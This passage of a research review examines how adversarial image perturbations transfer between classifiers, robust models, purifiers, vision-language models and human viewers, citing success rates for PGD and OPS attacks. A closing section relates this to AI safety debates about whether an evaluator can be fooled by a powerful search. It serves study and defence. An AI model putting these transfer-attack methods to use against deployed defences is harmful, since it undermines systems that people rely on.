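| 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each pixel value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness step. Yet training the source model with this budget raised targeted success on the transformer from 3.9% to 33.4%. CLIP is a harder test because it learned from captions rather than ImageNet labels. Success on CLIP rose from almost nothing to 26.7% with the more robust source model.

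Only the source model's training changed between the rows, so the data and architecture alone do not determine the transfer rate. But the comparison cannot show how robust training raised the rate. Robust training may have given the source model features that more networks use, or smoothed the gradients and made the attack easier to optimize.

Springer and colleagues looked for shared features more directly. They chose ten target images and 990 starting images, and altered each starting image until the source model's internal values resembled those for a target. They then gave the altered image and its target to another network and measured the cosine between its internal values for the two. With ViT as the receiving model, the average cosine was 0.066 for an ordinary source, 0.206 for a source robustly trained with a budget of 0.5, and 0.086 for one trained with a budget of 5. The other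 receiving models showed the same rise and fall. The individual cosines are less informative than this pattern, because some networks may produce fairly similar values for any two photographs and there was no baseline for unaltered pairs.

They conclude that ordinary networks share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. They suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so attacks made on them don't alter those features. It is less obvious why a little robustness helps attacks transfer. It may mainly remove the features that the smallest changes can reverse, and Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest successful perturbations were the most likely to exploit something specific to one network.

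Robust receiving models behaved differently. When the receiving model had a training budget of 3, attacks made on ordinary networks failed, and attacks made on more robust sources succeeded more often. Attacks seem to work best when the source's robustness is fairly close to the receiving model's.

### Whether robust networks converge

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, argued that robust networks of any architecture tend toward the same internal representations. They first had to deal with a flaw in the usual similarity measures, which can rate two networks as similar even when they use different features. For example, if one network recognizes cats by their ears and another by their tails, both will respond to most of the same pictures, because most pictures of cats show both features.

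Jones's post *a better index of similarity* explains the remedy, representation inversion. The researchers start from a picture of something else, such as a toucan, and change it by gradient descent until the network's internal values match those for a cat. For the tail network, this produces a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears. The ear network does not respond to that picture, which reveals the difference between the two networks. Across nine ImageNet architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on inverted ones.

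Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with robustly trained networks and found that similarity between architectures rose with robustness. They describe robust training as "a strong prior constraint" on the functions that diverse architectures can learn. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed much the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained two ResNets and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, each from two random initializations. The ResNets were already similar to each other after ordinary training, and after adversarial training, networks with different architectures were also highly similar.

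Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) retested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* and found partial support. They used four similarity measures on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. Similarity rose with robustness on inverted images from all three datasets, but on ordinary images it rose clearly only for full ImageNet. For ordinary images from the two smaller datasets, only a measure based on nearest neighbours showed a significant trend.

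They also found that robust networks agreed on the class of an ordinary image less often than standard networks did. This is partly expected, because robust networks are less accurate, and with many wrong classes available, two networks that are both wrong can give different answers. But their agreement was also far below the maximum possible given their accuracies.

To locate the disagreement, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same internal values. The new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally lower agreement, yet in most cases they agreed with one another more often than the original networks did, whether robust or standard. The networks had apparently learned similar features but combined them differently. An attack has to change the final answer, so similarity in the earlier layers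 may not be enough for it to transfer.

### Attacks made on robust networks

Awad and colleagues measured transfer between architectures after the same kind of robust training. They trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, with an L∞ budget of 2/255, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same architectures. For the main test, they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as receiving models, each in a robust and an ordinary version. They altered 2,000 ImageNet images with the attack that averages gradients over progressively brighter copies, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the receiving models' average accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean more transfer.

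| Source | Robust receiving models | Ordinary receiving models |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Attacks made using robust source models did more damage to both kinds of receiving model. This was also true when the attacks transferred from convolutional networks to transformers or the reverse. Within an architecture type, attacks transferred between robust convolutional networks lowered accuracy to 9.02%, and those transferred between robust transformers lowered it to 11.95%.

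The attack budget of 16/255 was eight times the budget used to train the robust networks, so they had little resistance left to any well-aimed attack. The robust DenseNet-121, for instance, classified 63.5% of unaltered images correctly but only 8.1% under direct PGD at 5/255. Still, attacks made on ordinary networks left the robust networks' accuracy at 48.09%, so fragility alone does not explain why attacks made on other robust networks were so much more damaging.

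Awad and colleagues think that robust networks rely on visible parts of objects, which many models use, while ordinary networks rely more on texture. They support this with maps of which pixels influence a network's output. For an image of an ostrich, the maps highlighted the head, body and legs in the robust DenseNet-121, and the feathers and background in the ordinary version. The explanation is plausible, but a few maps are weak evidence for a claim about 36 architectures.

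A stricter test in 2026 gave much lower transfer rates. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Hanrui Wang's team used four ordinary ImageNet classifiers and four robust ones. Each group had two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B). The team kept 500 images that every model under comparison classified correctly and set the perturbation budget at 4/255.

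To compare the models without attacking them, the team computed a sensitivity map of each image for each model. Each pixel value gets +1 or −1 according to the sign of the loss gradient there, or 0 if the gradient is negligible. The similarity of two models is the average cosine between their maps. It was consistently positive for two robust models, even when their architectures differed, and close to zero for pairs that included an ordinary model.

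Transfer followed the same pattern, but the raw rates were low. PGD examples made on one robust classifier fooled another in 5.8% of cases on average, while examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary classifiers in 2.8%. Robust models are hard to fool even with direct attacks, so the team also divided each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the receiving model. For example, a direct attack fooled the robust ViT-B on 42.0% of images and an attack made on the robust Swin-B fooled it on 13.6%, a ratio of about a third. The ratio averages about 18% across all twelve pairs of robust models. It stays near 3% for ordinary models, which direct attacks nearly always fool.

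These ratios may overstate what robust models share. If a robust model withstands a direct attack on most images, the images it gets wrong are presumably the hardest for it, and they may be hard for other models too. A test with random noise of the same size would help show how much of the transfer comes from difficult images. The sensitivity maps avoid this problem because they compare the directions of the models' weaknesses rather than their errors.

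### Near-zero similarity and strong transfer

The attack and the budget explain most of the apparent contradiction between the near-zero similarity of ordinary models and the high transfer rates in earlier experiments. The table gives the average success rate when Hanrui Wang's team attacked the ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on three other ordinary classifiers.

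| Attack | Any wrong class, 16/255 | Any wrong class, 4/255 | Chosen class, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

OPS, the attack that combines many image transformations, reaches a high success rate only with the larger budget and an untargeted goal. The team suspects that a change of 16/255 often damages an image so much that unrelated models fail on it. But PGD succeeds only 6.2% of the time under the same limit, so damage cannot be the whole explanation, and OPS must also find directions that the models share to some extent.

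The choice of source model matters as much. At 16/255, plain PGD examples made on the robust Swin-B fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, more often than OPS examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50. Springer and colleagues and Awad and colleagues had found the same advantage with other attacks. But among the robust classifiers, OPS did about as well as PGD at 4/255, averaging 5.9% against 5.8%. OPS is designed to find weaknesses that models share, so it adds little when PGD on the source model already finds them.

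A similarity near zero also leaves room for some shared weakness. A cosine of 0.02 would look like zero on a chart, but under the linear hypothesis it is enough for a perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image to move a second model's score nearly eight times as far as random noise would. A method that averages out the source model's peculiarities could exploit this weak overlap.

Sharing an architecture was not enough to produce much transfer in these tests. At 4/255, PGD examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and examples made on the robust one fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Many of the transfer rates between robust models with different architectures were higher.

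### Defences that fail together

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* concludes from these results that separately built defences may fail together. If a company keeps its model secret but trains it with a well-known robust training method, an attacker can practise on a public model trained the same way. Switching at random between several defences gives little protection if one perturbation works on all of them. A future attack that breaks one robust model could also break others that now seem safe.

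For robust classifiers this is still mostly a warning, since 5.8% is a low success rate. The evidence is stronger for purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. The team optimized its attack through one fast purifier and tested the resulting images on eight others, based on blurring, compression or diffusion models. At 4/255 the attack succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2% of images, compared with 5.0% to 32.8% for PGD examples made without accounting for any purifier. However, every system used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the attacker had full access to the classifier in each defence.

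The team found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about pictures. They kept the same language model and swapped the network that reads the image. Attacks on ordinary CLIP worked on three robust versions at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks on one robust version worked on another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with about 13% for a direct attack. The robust versions' shared architecture probably helps attacks transfer between them, but ordinary CLIP has that architecture too.

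As a remedy, the team proposes building defences whose remaining weaknesses differ and testing them against attacks made on other defences. Current robust training works against this diversity because it gives every network the same extra preference.

### Perturbations that affect people

The human visual system differs from an image classifier in its structure, how it learns and what it learns from. If perturbations computed to fool networks also mislead people, the cause must be broader than gradient descent or a shared training set.

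Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once so that the perturbations would depend on patterns that many networks use. They also added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the edges of the image roughly as the eye does, to keep the attack from using detail that a viewer could not see.

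In each trial, a person saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The short exposure leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections to act and causes enough mistakes for a small effect to show. The perturbations had an L∞ budget of 32/255, which is large enough to notice, but the researchers judged that someone with unlimited time would still see the original animal.

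Elsayed and colleagues used two control conditions to test whether the perturbations steer people's choices or only degrade the image. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its relation to the picture. If people did worse only because the images were degraded, they should do equally badly with this version. In the other, neither available answer was right. A person might see an aeroplane, altered toward "dog" with a budget of 40/255, and have to choose between cat and dog. Any pull toward "dog" must then come from the perturbation. They found that the perturbations did influence people's choices.

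Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, likewise found that perturbations made to fool networks bias human choices. They attribute this less to the networks' detailed architecture than to a shared sensitivity to higher-order statistics of natural images, meaning relations among many pixels at once. This supports the view that data play a role in transfer, in the broad sense that people and networks both learn from images of the same world.

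A bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a network's confident error. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a far stronger effect on people by attacking robustly trained networks. The networks had L2 training budgets of 1, 3 or 10. The perturbations had L2 lengths of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a length of 30 is about 20 brightness steps per pixel value. People saw each image for up to 0.8 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the 2018 experiment.

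Perturbations made on the robust networks often changed the class that people reported, and could steer their answers toward a chosen class. Random changes of the same size had no effect, and perturbations made on ordinary networks had very little. Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern in machines, where perturbations made on a robust network fooled models that those made on an ordinary network could not. The results also show that people do not share most of the weaknesses of ordinary networks at this perturbation size, so exposure to the same visual world is not enough to produce those weaknesses.

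Some of these altered images may not be adversarial examples by the usual definition. If most people say an altered picture of a dog shows a bird, the picture's true class is in doubt, and a network that answers "bird" has not clearly made a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that robust networks and people use some of the same features than that they make the same errors.

Other experiments tested whether people can tell how a network will label a strange image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they often can, for images including television static, altered digits and photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this interpretation. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across people and images, and it fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled the choice of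 images and answers. People seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour.

That criticism applies less to the 2018 experiment. Elsayed and colleagues had removed images in which colour or brightness revealed the class, such as dogs on large green lawns. Guessing from colour also would not distinguish a perturbation from its upside-down copy. Reznik and colleagues concluded in 2026 that robustness does not guarantee that a network categorizes images as people do.

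### Whether such errors can be trained away

Some people who work on AI safety see adversarial examples as a test of whether learned systems can ever be reliable when someone searches hard for their mistakes. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, predicted that functions learned by gradient descent would keep odd flaws that a powerful search could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought it more likely that getting every perturbed image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most images right. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both.

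The results on people give Christiano's view some support. If an attacker can fool a robust network only by also changing what people see, the network's remaining errors look less like arbitrary flaws. Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier also gives the view some support, because the L2 changes that finally fooled it included erasing part of a 9's loop, which turned the digit into a 4 or a 7. Photograph classifiers, however, are still far from this standard. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of images at 8/255, a change that rarely alters what a person sees.

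A sceptic can reply that adversarial training leaves the underlying problem in place. It teaches a network to rely less on certain features, but only within a set of changes specified in advance, and it requires the right label for every changed image. Small perturbations of photographs meet both conditions, but a system that judges whether a plan of action is good meets neither when a search can propose any plan. Asking people to label the unusual cases is slow, and the experiments on human viewers suggest that a search could find cases that mislead them too.

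The sceptic also points out that networks often rely on fine detail where people rely on shape, and that they may answer confidently when the two conflict. This suggests that networks have a different inductive bias from people, and that removing some of the resulting errors does not remove the difference.

One answer is that convolutional networks emphasize fine detail and that this emphasis fades in large transformers. Researchers measure it with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People classify these pictures by shape about 96% of the time, and a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, a record for a model at the time. This answer also fits Caro and colleagues' finding that perturbations for transformers contain lower frequencies than those for convolutional networks.

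The large model may have come closer to people because of its size alone, or because of the data and training choices its designers made along with it. Agreement with people on these pictures is also weak evidence of how a model handles small perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers classified only 11% to 14% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at 2/255, so replacing convolution with attention does not make a network robust.
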